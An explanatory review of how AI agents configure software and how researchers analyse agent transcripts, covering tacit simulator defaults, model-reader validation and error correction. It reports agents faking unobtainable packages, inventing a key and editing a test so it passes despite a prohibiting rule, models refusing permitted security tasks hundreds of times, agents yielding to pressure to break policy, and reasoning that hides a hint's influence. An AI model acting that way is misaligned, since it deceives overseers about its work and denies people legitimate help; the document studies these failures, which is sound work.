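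A later reader would also have trouble finding out what the default was. Lie and colleagues describe it in one place as the default of a density constructor (the code that creates the density model) and in another as something absent from the agent's code. JutulDarcy's current documentation fits the second description better. It lists a default reference density of zero for that constructor and a default compressibility of 1.0, far outside the range it calls typical, so calling the constructor without arguments would be unlikely to produce a working reservoir model. The simulator more likely attaches its own density law to any new model. The script in JutulDarcy's worked example *Two phase gravity segregation* explicitly replaces that default, which is the step missing from the reference model. But the documentation covers a later version than the 0.3.3 used in the study, and the only sure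 way to learn the value is to install the old version and check.

People make the same mistake. In *Density profile in latent heat model*, a post on a geodynamics forum, a user of the simulator ASPECT describes a model that was supposed to be incompressible. When the user plotted the results, density rose steadily with depth inside each layer. The manual listed a small non-zero compressibility as the default. A record of the user's decisions could not have revealed this setting, because the user had not chosen it.

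### Three descriptions, three rebuilds

Lie and colleagues then asked the agent to describe the finished model in three ways. A "reproduction prompt" gave step-by-step instructions for recreating it exactly, a technical report set out the equations and parameters without referring to any particular simulator, and a single paragraph summarised the model in the style of a journal article. They gave each text to a fresh agent that could not see the original code or ask anyone questions. All three agents produced simulations that ran and looked physically plausible, but none matched the reference.

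| | From the reproduction prompt | From the technical report | From the journal-style paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid density | Compressible, like the reference | Constant | Constant |
| Random rock properties | Different values | Different values | Different values |
| Producing wells | Same places | Same places | Moved into a symmetric pattern |
| Shape of the dome | Same | Same | Different formulas and pore volume |

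The rock properties differed even though the reproduction prompt included the random seed, 12345, and required the same random values. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not the order in which the program assigns them to cells and properties. Suppose a layer has two cells and the first four random numbers are r1 to r4. The reference code drew permeability for the whole layer and then porosity, so the permeabilities came from r1 and r2 and the porosities from r3 and r4. The rebuilt code drew both properties for one cell before starting the next, so its permeabilities came from r1 and r3 and its porosities from r2 and r4. Only the first cell's permeability and the last cell's porosity match. In a layer of 100,000 cells, almost none of the values match.

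This did little harm in the test, because each cell's value was independent of its neighbours' and the differences tended to average out. Real rock has connected channels and barriers, and if the model had included those, a different draw could have moved a channel from one well to another.

In the journal-style rebuild, the new agent had to invent the positions of the three producing wells because the paragraph said only that they were in the interior. It also chose its own formulas for the dome and the layers. Those formulas changed the pore volume, which changed both the initial amount of fluid in the reservoir and the amount of water the agent had to inject to reach one pore volume.

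A full transcript would help with only some of these differences. The first agent specified the order of the random draws, the well positions and the dome formula in its code but left them out when it condensed the model into prose. Somebody could recover them from the transcript, which includes the code. The compressibility was in neither the prose nor the code, so even a full transcript would not have recovered it.

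### What one rebuild per description can support

Lie and colleagues interpret the three rebuilds as showing that the more abstract the description, the more the result differs from the reference. That may well be true, but the experiment is too small to establish it. It includes only one rebuild from each text, so a difference between two rebuilds could come from the texts or from ordinary variation between runs.

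Take the density. Suppose that every rebuilding agent has a one in three chance of ending up with compressible fluids, whatever it reads. The probability that exactly one of three does so is

3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9,

or 44%. So a split of one compressible and two constant would turn up nearly half the time even if the descriptions made no difference at all. The researchers half concede this themselves. Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to your simulator*, their own less formal account of the project, write of the three density choices that "None of these outcomes was predetermined", and put the variation down to agents settling an open question on their own.

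They also write that none of the three texts mentioned compressibility. This is hard to accept for the journal-style paragraph, because the published version states that the flow "uses constant densities" and gives the two numbers. An agent that then builds a model with constant densities is following its instructions. The error was in the paragraph, which the first agent wrote about its own model, perhaps because its context contained two density figures and nothing about how they varied with pressure. The third rebuild is therefore an example of a false description and the second of an incomplete one, and a tacit default led to both.

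The match in the reproduction-prompt rebuild may come from a shared default rather than from the text. This would be the case if the rebuild's agent left the density to the simulator, as the first agent had. The match could then disappear with a newer version of JutulDarcy.

Several of the findings hold despite the objection, because they need only one example. The reference model ran with a density law that no one had chosen or logged, which would be true even if no one had rebuilt it. The technical report was compatible with at least two reservoirs that behave differently, the reference and the rebuild. A seed doesn't determine the random values unless the order in which they are drawn is also specified. The journal-style paragraph gives no coordinates for the interior wells, so a correct rebuild from it would have been luck.

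These results can't show how often agents inherit a default that matters, how often a rebuild goes wrong, or how much worse a short description is than a long one. Ten rebuilds of each text would be a start, because the differences between texts could then be compared with the spread among rebuilds of one text. It would also take several texts of each kind, because another journal-style summary might not have contained the words "constant densities".

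### Eighteen teams and one specification

Lie and colleagues compare their result with a much larger exercise among human modellers. The 11th Society of Petroleum Engineers Comparative Solution Project, or SPE11, asked research groups and companies to simulate the same underground stores of carbon dioxide. The organisers tried to make the task unambiguous by testing early drafts on likely participants, publishing the final specification, sharing sample input files and holding workshops before the deadline. Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* that 45 groups signed up and 18 produced results good enough to include.

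The results still differed. For one version of the problem, a slice through a reservoir under the sea, the 18 teams submitted 34 sets of results. In most of them, hardly any carbon dioxide got into the sealing rock. But estimates of how much free gas would reach a second storage zone varied by a factor of two to three, even within the main group.

To find out why, Nordbotten and colleagues defined a distance between any two sets of results, scaled so that two submissions at the median distance on every measure are 1 apart. The average over all pairs was 1.31. Among the 16 submissions that used standard methods on the prescribed grid and were nominally much the same, the average was still 0.89. By comparison, a team that moderately refined its own grid moved its result by about 0.50.

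Switching simulators seemed to affect the results no more than switching teams did. Two teams each ran the problem on two simulators, and their paired results were 0.62 and 0.91 apart. Three different teams that used the same commercial simulator were between 0.62 and 0.78 apart. Nordbotten and colleagues acknowledge that these are far too few comparisons to rank the two effects, but they conclude that human choices missing from the teams' questionnaires had at least as much influence as the computational choices the teams reported.

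Lie and colleagues are well placed to compare this with their rebuilds, since three of the four also worked on SPE11, but the parallel is looser than they suggest when they call it the same phenomenon. Nordbotten and colleagues reached their conclusion by elimination, and the differences that the reported choices don't explain include plain mistakes. One team placed a well 100 metres too high, and another used the wrong condition at the top boundary. Teams or organisers had to correct about 80% of the data that the study kept. Defaults probably add to the spread too, because time steps and solver tolerances contribute to it and modellers often leave those to the software, but nobody can tell how much they add.

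SPE11 has many independent attempts at one specification, so it is far better evidence than the JutulGPT study that a careful text doesn't fully determine a simulation. But it has no record of how each team worked, so the causes of most differences between the attempts are unknown. The JutulGPT study has only three rebuilds, but its complete log let the researchers trace one large difference to a single missing line.

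### Recording the inherited values

The obvious remedy is to ask the running system for its values, once before the agent starts and once after it finishes. PostgreSQL makes this easy. PostgreSQL's *pg_settings* describes a built-in table with each setting's current value, the source of that value, the value the server assumes at start-up if nobody supplies one, and whether a change is still waiting for a restart. After the invented run, part of it would look like this:

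```
name                 setting  unit  source              boot_val
max_connections      500            configuration file  100
shared_buffers       524288   8kB   configuration file  16384
temp_buffers         1024     8kB   default             1024
transaction_buffers  1024     8kB   default             0
work_mem             4096     kB    default             4096
```

The snapshot's rows for `work_mem` and `temp_buffers` show that both settings were in force at their default values, which the transcript does not record. Comparing this snapshot with the earlier one would also show that `transaction_buffers` had risen from 32 blocks to 1,024 without a tool call.

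A program that lists only the differences between the two snapshots will leave out `work_mem`, which was 4 MB both before and after the run, even though its effect grew fivefold. The record therefore has to include both full snapshots, and somebody has to check the unchanged values against the changed ones.

The `source` column can also be misleading. The line `shared_buffers = 128MB` was already in the configuration file before the agent edited it, so the earlier snapshot would also list the file as the source, even though the operator may never have looked at the line. Similarly, the column shows `default` whether the agent considered a setting and kept it or overlooked it. A snapshot shows which values were in force, but it is no better than the transcript for distinguishing those two cases.

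The table also omits the options of any extension that the process answering the query hasn't loaded. Any user can change `work_mem` for a single session, so a snapshot taken through the scaffold's connection won't include a larger value that the web application sets for its own session.

Saving the configuration files instead is simpler but may capture only part of the configuration. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a study that proposes a formal language for describing agents, examined 835 agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nearly half were split between a settings file and Python code, and no single file contained the whole specification. Many that looked incomplete were probably fine, since the surrounding software fills gaps from code, environment variables and its own defaults, but someone who has only the file cannot see those values.

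Simulators that users control through code may have no table of settings to query. Lie and colleagues want developers to make the software log its defaults, such as a compressible density that a constructor now applies silently. They add that this won't happen unless developers make it a goal.

Pinning versions means recording the exact version of every component and installing the same ones later. It takes fewer resources than a snapshot and complements it. Lie and colleagues recommend keeping the generated code and its parameters together with pinned versions of the simulator and all its dependencies. Their paper lists the versions they used, so readers can at least recover the density default.

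If a transcript doesn't record the software version, a later reader can't count on the current manual to show which defaults applied. When PostgreSQL's developers turned JIT compilation off by default, Vondra deleted a sentence giving the old default from the documentation. He explained in *Re: Change default of jit to off* that the project had changed many defaults over the years, some of them more important, and that he couldn't find one whose entry mentioned its former value. Pinning the version keeps a default from changing but doesn't bring it to anyone's attention, and it doesn't cover defaults that depend on the machine. PostgreSQL, for instance, picks its method for extending data files according to what the operating system offers.

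Neither measure makes the agent review the settings it inherits. For that, Lie and colleagues propose that the agent keep a checklist of every choice the current configuration leaves to defaults, and either log each one or ask the user to confirm it. A similar approach is already in use for missing data. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes an agent for modelling wells that flags missing or inconsistent inputs instead of silently assuming them, because bad assumptions about a well can be dangerous. Unlike a missing entry in a spreadsheet, a default inside the simulator leaves no visible gap. The checklist therefore has to come from the software, through a snapshot or the constructors' own definitions, because an agent that writes it from memory will leave out the same settings it would have overlooked without a list.

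Length is the other difficulty. An agent that has to comment on every PostgreSQL setting will probably write "default is fine" several hundred times, and the transcript will then make every default look considered, even if the agent considered none. A user who has to confirm them all will stop reading. It makes more sense to begin with the settings whose effect depends on something the agent changed. In the invented run, a simple rule such as "if `max_connections` goes up, review every per-session and per-operation memory limit" would have directed the agent to `work_mem` and `temp_buffers`. Someone who knows enough about databases has to write that rule, and it covers only the interactions that person thought of.

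## Turning transcripts into findings about behaviour

Suppose a researcher has kept the transcripts of 1,000 runs of the PostgreSQL task and suspects that agents often raise `max_connections` without reviewing the memory limits that depend on it. One transcript is enough to show that this can happen. To find out how often it happens, or whether it does any harm, the researcher has to turn all 1,000 transcripts into a table with one row per run, and can make mistakes at every step.

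*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) divides log analysis into defining the purpose, organising the logs, exploring them, narrowing the question, building an automatic scanner, validating it and using the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives four principles that largely overlap with these steps: decide what the analysis has to establish, confirm that the record is complete enough, get labels that people have checked, and measure how the labels relate to outcomes.

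### From a suspicion to a rubric

Which mistakes matter depends on the purpose of the search. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of coding agents that delete databases. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that this happens, and people can easily check each flagged case, so the search should miss as few as possible. To estimate how often it happens, researchers also have to limit false alarms.

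The record must contain the evidence needed to answer the researcher's question. Without the model's reasoning, a researcher can't tell whether the agent overlooked `work_mem`. If the transcript includes every response, the researcher can check whether the agent raised `max_connections` and wrote nothing about memory per client. To find out whether the agent had read the warning about many sessions, the researcher also needs the documentation page as the model received it.

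Reading some transcripts before building anything saves a lot of trouble. Dubois and colleagues give a worked example using Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string. Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some low-scoring runs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. They then searched all responses for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

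In the PostgreSQL runs, a keyword search for `work_mem` would also produce false positives, because the word appears in every transcript in which the agent opened the documentation page on memory, whether or not the agent considered the setting. Anyone who reads ten of these transcripts will notice the problem and can write a rule that avoids it.

Such a rule is a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows a given behaviour. For the PostgreSQL runs it might be:

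1. If no tool call raises `max_connections`, label the run "no" and stop.
2. If any of the model's own responses mentions `work_mem`, or the memory that each client or query may use, label the run "no" and stop. Text in tool results does not count.
3. Otherwise label the run "yes" and cite the call that raised the setting.

Some cases are still borderline, such as an agent that writes only "memory looks fine". The reported rate also depends on the choice of denominator. If 93 of 1,000 runs get a "yes" and only 400 raised `max_connections`, the behaviour occurred in 9% of all runs but in 23% of the runs where it was possible.

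### People and model readers

People can apply the rubric themselves, but reading 1,000 transcripts takes a long time when each may be as long as a short book. Researchers therefore often use a model reader, a language model that reads transcripts and labels them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built an open-source tool for this with Meridian Labs and describes it in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Inspect Scout can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Its ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use commands that aren't installed. The last of these needs no model reader, because a program can search the tool outputs for the standard error message.

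When Dubois and colleagues tried their model reader on a few transcripts, it sometimes carried on with the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript. Model readers also report things that aren't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation and a citation before the label. They suggest splitting long transcripts, because readers tend to lose track of material in the middle. Splitting works for behaviours that show up in a single message. To show that something is missing, such as any mention of `work_mem`, the reader has to cover the whole run, or a program has to combine the labels from all the pieces.

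Validation means comparing the reader's labels with labels from people, preferably people who don't know what the reader decided. Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal scanner on 400 samples. It scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and 99.0% of its labels were right when it had to distinguish four degrees of refusal. These scores are excellent, but refusal is fairly easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied all the reference labels. After reviewing the results, they also widened the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the scanner again on the same validation set, whereas Kirgis and colleagues advise validating on transcripts that weren't used to refine the rubric. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced the scores. This matters because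 they themselves advise validating again when the model changes.

### Correcting the count

Suppose the model reader flags 12% of the PostgreSQL runs. On the validation set it caught 80% of the true cases and correctly cleared 95% of the other runs. If t is the true rate, the flags come from two sources, true cases that the reader caught and other runs that it flagged by mistake:

0.12 = 0.80 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

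Solving for t gives (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 9%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In general:

true rate = (share flagged + share correctly cleared − 1) / (share caught + share correctly cleared − 1)

For 1,000 runs, the figures come to roughly this:

| | Reader flags | Reader clears | Total |
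|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| Behaviour absent | 45 | 862 | 907 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The raw 12% is close to 9%, but more than a third of the flagged runs are false alarms. Anyone who uses a flagged run as an illustration therefore has to read it first.

With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. Near 20%, the mistakes cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for agents, reports a classifier that caught 82.5% of the flawed packages and cleared 94.2% of the sound ones. Correcting for its errors moved the estimated share of flawed packages only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

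The corrected figure is also uncertain because the 80% and 95% are themselves estimates. If they come from 50 true cases and 100 other runs, Lee and colleagues' basic variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 15% for the true rate. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which applies to the great majority of runs. If people label 400 other runs instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 5% to 13%.

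If people check only the flagged runs, they find the reader's false alarms but none of its misses. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample from each class, say 60 flagged runs and 60 cleared ones. In the example, people would find about 37 true cases among the flagged runs and 1 among the cleared ones. A researcher who pools the 120 runs would conclude that the reader catches 37 of 38 true cases, or 97%, and clears only 59 of the 82 others, or 72%. The correction then gives a negative rate. To avoid this, the researcher has to weight each checked run by the number of runs it represents, which is 2 for a flagged run and nearly 15 for a cleared one.

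Correcting the count with a random sample is simpler. Suppose people label 200 runs picked at random and find 19 true cases, while the reader flagged 24 of the same runs. The reader has overcounted by 5 in 200, or 2.5 percentage points, and subtracting this from the reader's 12% gives 9.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method is more precise than the 1978 formula. Lee and colleagues reply that the method becomes biased if the behaviour is more or less common in the labelled runs than in the rest, while the older formula still works as long as the reader's error rates are the same in both groups.

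The reader's error rates may well differ between agents. For example, two agents might both neglect memory in 10% of runs, but the reader might catch 80% of the cases from one and only 40% from the other, whose responses are long and mention memory in passing. If the false alarm rate is 5% for both, the reader flags 12.5% of the first agent's runs and 8.5% of the second's. A researcher who corrects both figures with the error rates measured on the first agent gets 10% and 4.7%, and wrongly concludes that the second agent neglects memory about half as often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using the same error rates for two models answering biology questions made the better model look worse. Anyone who compares agents therefore needs some human labels for each one.

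No formula can recover the true rate of a fault from the results of a reader that misses nearly every case. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model reader for agents that handle customer transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper rightly concludes that a near-zero rate from such a reader is almost no evidence about the true rate.

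### What command histories show about environment setup

Some of the best evidence on configuration comes from agents that set up software environments, meaning the packages, versions and files a program needs to run. Researchers usually judge these agents by whether the program's own tests run or pass at the end.

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, wanted to know where agents go wrong before that point. They took 323 code repositories with working installation instructions and had language models insert errors, such as a wrong file path or steps in the wrong order. After filtering by programs, a model and people, and then recombining the errors, they had 4,201 sets of instructions with 9,471 known errors. From each run they extracted the agent's diagnosis of the errors, its suggested fixes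 and its final setup script. They could then score each stage separately:

| Agent | Errors described correctly | Correct fix suggested | Environment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with no scaffold | 39.6% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run with Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

OpenHands is a general coding agent, and Repo2Run specialises in environment setup. Kuang and colleagues found that, with the same model, the two diagnosed errors about equally well, but Repo2Run produced twice as many working environments. The final results alone would not have shown that the difference arose after diagnosis. The researchers also found runs in which agents suggested the right fix but left it out of the script, and others in which agents introduced new faults while repairing old ones.

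Kuang and colleagues interpret the drop from fixes to working environments as a weakness in turning feedback into action, but part of the drop arises because the instructions contain 2.25 errors on average and one unrepaired error can be enough to make the setup fail. If Repo2Run had a 47.3% chance of fixing each error independently, it would fix two out of two in 22% of cases, very close to the 22.9% in the table. The same calculation gives 13% for OpenHands, a little above its 10.6%, so it may have an additional weakness. The middle columns also depend on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that judged whether a description or fix matched the known answer. Kuang and colleagues report 98.5% agreement between this model and people, but on the different task of filtering the inserted errors.

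An environment that appears to work may be fake. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents small repositories that needed a package nobody could legitimately obtain, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or changed the tests. Matter ran Repo2Run and another setup agent, SetupX, which adds model-based checks of the result. In the final comparison, the tests passed in 15 of 16 runs with each agent. For both agents, most such runs also passed the agent's own checks, which in Repo2Run's case only confirm that the test files load.

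The command histories showed how the agents got these passes. The agents tried to install the package the normal way, failed, wrote a local stand-in with the same name, and ran the tests against it. Most never opened the file that explained where the real package came from. In one modified benchmark repository, a test needed a secret key that wasn't there. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and built a package that returned it. It then edited the test to expect a signature made with the invented key, and the final result was a pass.

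Matter also added a rule against stand-ins to SetupX's prompt. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with 16 of 16 without the rule. In the logs of two of those 15 runs, the agent cites the rule and then creates the package anyway, in one case with the comment "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." Matter points out that what the agent wrote before acting is not necessarily why it acted.

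The most effective remedy combined a direct rule, a tool for reporting the problem, and an automatic stop once the agent had reported it. On a simple agent built for the study, fabrication fell from 16 of 16 runs to none for each of two models. Even a true fabrication rate of 17% would produce no cases in 16 runs about one time in twenty. The remedy's effect also depended on the scaffold. When Matter added it to Repo2Run's existing prompt and commands, the agent still fabricated the package in all 16 runs.

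Matter uses an impossible task, so every pass is a fabrication and can be labelled without a model reading the transcript. This method reveals little about the runs that didn't pass. With a strict prompt and no reporting tool, one model fabricated in only 3 of 16 runs, but the other 13 reached the step limit and might have fabricated given more steps. The method also doesn't work on ordinary repositories, where a pass may be honest and somebody has to read the commands to find out.

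### 6,390 attempts at security tasks

A failure can be as misleading as a pass. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, in which nine models attempted each of 71 security tasks ten times. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The researchers asked whether the failures reflected the models' abilities.

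About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. A pass rate counts these long transcripts as failed attempts at the task, although B4 had barely tried it. Another model, B5, produced a refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

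Other models worked for a while, declared the task impossible or asked the user for help, and then stopped calling tools. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare each message with a list of statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". Three models made statements of this kind in 20–60% of their messages on unsolved tasks. Reading one message at a time gave more reliable labels than reading whole transcripts, but scanning 90 failed runs this way cost about £30 per statement. Scanning all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per statement if they were equally long.

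The evidence for the two kinds of refusal differs in strength. The figures for B4 come from counting messages, tool calls and exact phrases across the whole set, which a program can do almost without error. The 20–60% figure comes from a model that scanned only a small set of tasks, and the researchers only spot-checked its labels. UK AISI acknowledges that statistical validation would have been better. Also, one figure is a share of transcripts, while the other is a share of the messages within them.

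### The airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to change a published type of score on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 airline customer service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a written policy. The score, pass^5, is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on each of five tries, averaged over the tasks.

The researchers began with tasks that fewer than 5% of attempts had solved and tasks on which the more capable models did relatively worse, and used the patterns they found to write a rubric. Two models then used the rubric, the airline's policy and the answer key to classify failed runs as the fault of the agent or the benchmark. Finally, people checked every task and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated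 customer, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. Without those 25 tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The size of the rise doesn't show that the faults had been hiding what the models could do, because it would have been about as large if the 25 removed tasks had simply been hard. If both averages are right, the removed tasks averaged about 1.6%, because (1.6 + 40.0) / 2 = 20.8. Removing any 25 tasks that no model solved would raise the average to 41.6%. The search also started from tasks with low success rates, so some of the rise comes from how the tasks were selected.

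The manual checks address this objection, because people identified a specific fault in each task, such as a flight with two different dates or a grading error that rejected correct actions. A team at Amazon had also reviewed the 50 tasks by hand and flagged 24, 20 of which were among the 25. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own analysis. Two reviews that picked tasks at random would share about 12, so the overlap is good evidence that most of the faults are real.

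It is weaker evidence for the figure of 40.0%, the models' score on the remaining tasks. If someone repaired the 25 faulty tasks, the models might score higher or lower on them than on the others, and only new runs would show which. The rubric also stops at once if a run succeeded, so the readers could find only faults that lower scores. A task that raises scores by accepting a wrong answer would have stayed in.

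Kirgis and colleagues also used the transcripts to measure how often agents gave in to pressure, which the score doesn't measure. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their scores were roughly equal.

### Do model readers only move the problem?

One objection to using a model to read transcripts is that the model is fallible too, so it needs an evaluator, which in turn needs another, and so on. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that it costs less than running more tests.

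The first part of this answer is doubtful as a general rule. One of their own readers found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, and the other found 24 and flagged 9. Without the manual check, the reported share of faulty tasks would have been 70% or 66% instead of 50%. In a joint testing exercise that UK AISI describes, model judges and human annotators disagreed about the safety of agent runs in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for another, mostly because the judges were more lenient.

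The regress stops at the human labels. Nobody has to trust the reader, because people can label a sample, measure how often the reader is wrong, and correct the result for those errors, including the uncertainty in the correction. This often takes a few hundred labels for each kind of agent, and it works only as well as people can label. If two experts can't agree on whether "memory looks fine" counts as considering `work_mem`, no reader can be right about it, and the rubric needs another line to settle the case.

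Much of the problem can be avoided in configuration work, because a program can check which settings changed, whether the agent restarted the server and whether the word `work_mem` occurs in a response. It makes sense to use the model reader only for what remains, such as judging whether a sentence amounts to a reason.

### Why a pattern in the logs isn't yet a cause

Once every run has a label, researchers can compare successes with failures. Suppose that agents reviewed the memory limits in 500 of the 1,000 PostgreSQL runs, and that 80% of those runs passed a load test, against 50% of the others. This difference would not by itself show that reviewing the limits helps.

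Runs in which the agent reviews memory can have an 80% pass rate, against 50% for other runs, even if the review makes no difference. Suppose 500 runs have easy workloads, with a 90% pass rate, and 500 have hard ones, with a 40% pass rate, whether or not the agent reviews memory. Agents review memory in 400 of the easy runs, perhaps because they have budget to spare, and in 100 of the hard ones. The reviewed runs then include 360 + 40 = 400 passes out of 500, or 80%, and the others 90 + 160 = 250 out of 500, or 50%. Comparing runs of equal difficulty removes the difference, but this requires a record of how hard each workload was.

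Differences in transcript length can also produce misleading correlations. In AISI's study, runs with fewer than 100 messages tended to succeed, while many failures went on for hundreds. If a harmless habit has a 0.2% chance of appearing in any message, it will appear in about 15% of runs with 80 messages and 80% of runs with 800, so it will look like a strong predictor of failure. The direction of causation can also be unclear. Long messages of resignation were associated with fewer tool calls in AISI's data, but a model may write such messages because it is already stuck for unrelated reasons.

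Kirgis and colleagues recommend first measuring how common the behaviour is among successes and among failures, then calculating the ratio of success rates with and without it, and then fitting a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and models. Even then, they advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. AISI's researchers are similarly careful, saying only that B4 might have solved more tasks if it had stopped refusing.

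If in 9% of runs the agent raises `max_connections` without mentioning memory, that is the rate for this model, scaffold, prompt and set of tasks. The operator can't tell from this rate whether the model, the wording of the prompt or the layout of the documentation is responsible. To find out, somebody has to change one of them and run the task again.

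## The reason an agent states and the cause of its choice

The reason an agent gives for a setting may not be what caused its choice, so finding the cause can still require an experiment. In the invented run, the agent wrote "Setting shared_buffers to 25% of memory" and then set the value to 4 GB, but it may not have chosen 4 GB because of the 25% rule.

Concluding that an agent's stated reason caused its choice requires three assumptions. The text has to include whatever affected the choice. The model has to have written the text while choosing, rather than to present a value it had already settled on. And a different reason would have to lead to a different value.

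The transcript doesn't establish any of these. The sentence followed a block of reasoning that the provider had encrypted, so the model may have settled on 4 GB before it wrote the sentence. A model also generates text in order, so a reason can affect only what comes after it. The solver tuner of You and colleagues has to output its edits first and its rationale last. The rationale therefore can't have produced the edits, though it may repeat what the model worked out in its hidden reasoning.

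An agent's stated reason can be right in two senses. It may correctly describe how the choice depends on the circumstances. For example, "25% of memory" is a correct description of a cache setting if the agent would give a server with more memory a proportionally larger cache. An experimenter can test this by changing the amount of memory. Or the written reason may be a step in producing the choice, so that different words would produce a different value, which an experimenter can test by changing the words. "25% of memory" could be a good description even if deleting it would not change the cache size.

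### A rule or a memorised value

Suppose the model had met many example configurations with 4 GB during its training and simply reproduced the number. On a server with 16 GB, the rule and the memorised value give the same result, so the transcript fits both equally well. A thousand more transcripts of the same task wouldn't help, because both explanations predict 4 GB in all of them. They differ on servers of other sizes:

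| Memory | 25% rule | Memorised value | 25% rule with a cap of 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 2 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 16 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| 64 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB | 8 GB |

The obvious test is to tell the agent that the server has 64 GB. The operator's request and the output of the memory command both give the old figure, so both have to change. The edited run also has to start before the early response in which the agent rejected 8 GB because it was more than 40% of memory. On a 64 GB server, 8 GB is only 12.5%, so leaving that response in the context would give the model a history that no longer makes sense.

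The result may be mixed, for example if the agent sets 16 GB in 18 of 30 edited runs and 4 GB in the other 12. The amount of memory then evidently affects the choice, but the rule doesn't determine the value by itself. If the agent also wrote "25% of memory" as its reason in the 12 runs, that reason is false, since 4 GB is 6.25% of 64 GB, and the same sentence in the original run is weak evidence that the agent applied the rule there. If it instead wrote something like "a standard starting value" in those runs, its stated reasons vary with the values, and the original sentence becomes more believable.

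Even a result of 30 out of 30 would not show where the agent got the rule. The agent had read it on the documentation page but may have known it already. If someone changed the page to recommend 15% and the agent then set 2.4 GB on the 16 GB server, the page would be the likely source.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is complete by planting a hint. They take a question that the model answers correctly and ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions that influence. *CRoS* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason more faithfully, counts only the cases where a correct answer became the hinted wrong one, and measures how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint's influence.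 It uses open-ended questions because a model can easily pick the hinted option in a multiple-choice question by guessing.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that were influenced by hints, from 12 open-weight models whose full reasoning anyone can read. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. It acknowledged the hint in neither in 11.8% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in both in about a third. A reader who saw only the answers would therefore find no acknowledgment of the hint in 67% of cases. Readers of transcripts from the big commercial models are in roughly the same position, though those models may disclose influences more or less often than the open ones.

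These tests usually put hints in the user's message, but a configuring agent gets much of its information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of putting the same hint in the user's message and in a tool result. They asked 15 open-weight models for help with matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the hint was a text that revealed the user's leanings. The text was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as a series of emails, from which the model had to infer it.

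The researchers then took the answers that matched the preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when the text came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. A second model reader found higher disclosure rates for all 15 models but the same main patterns.

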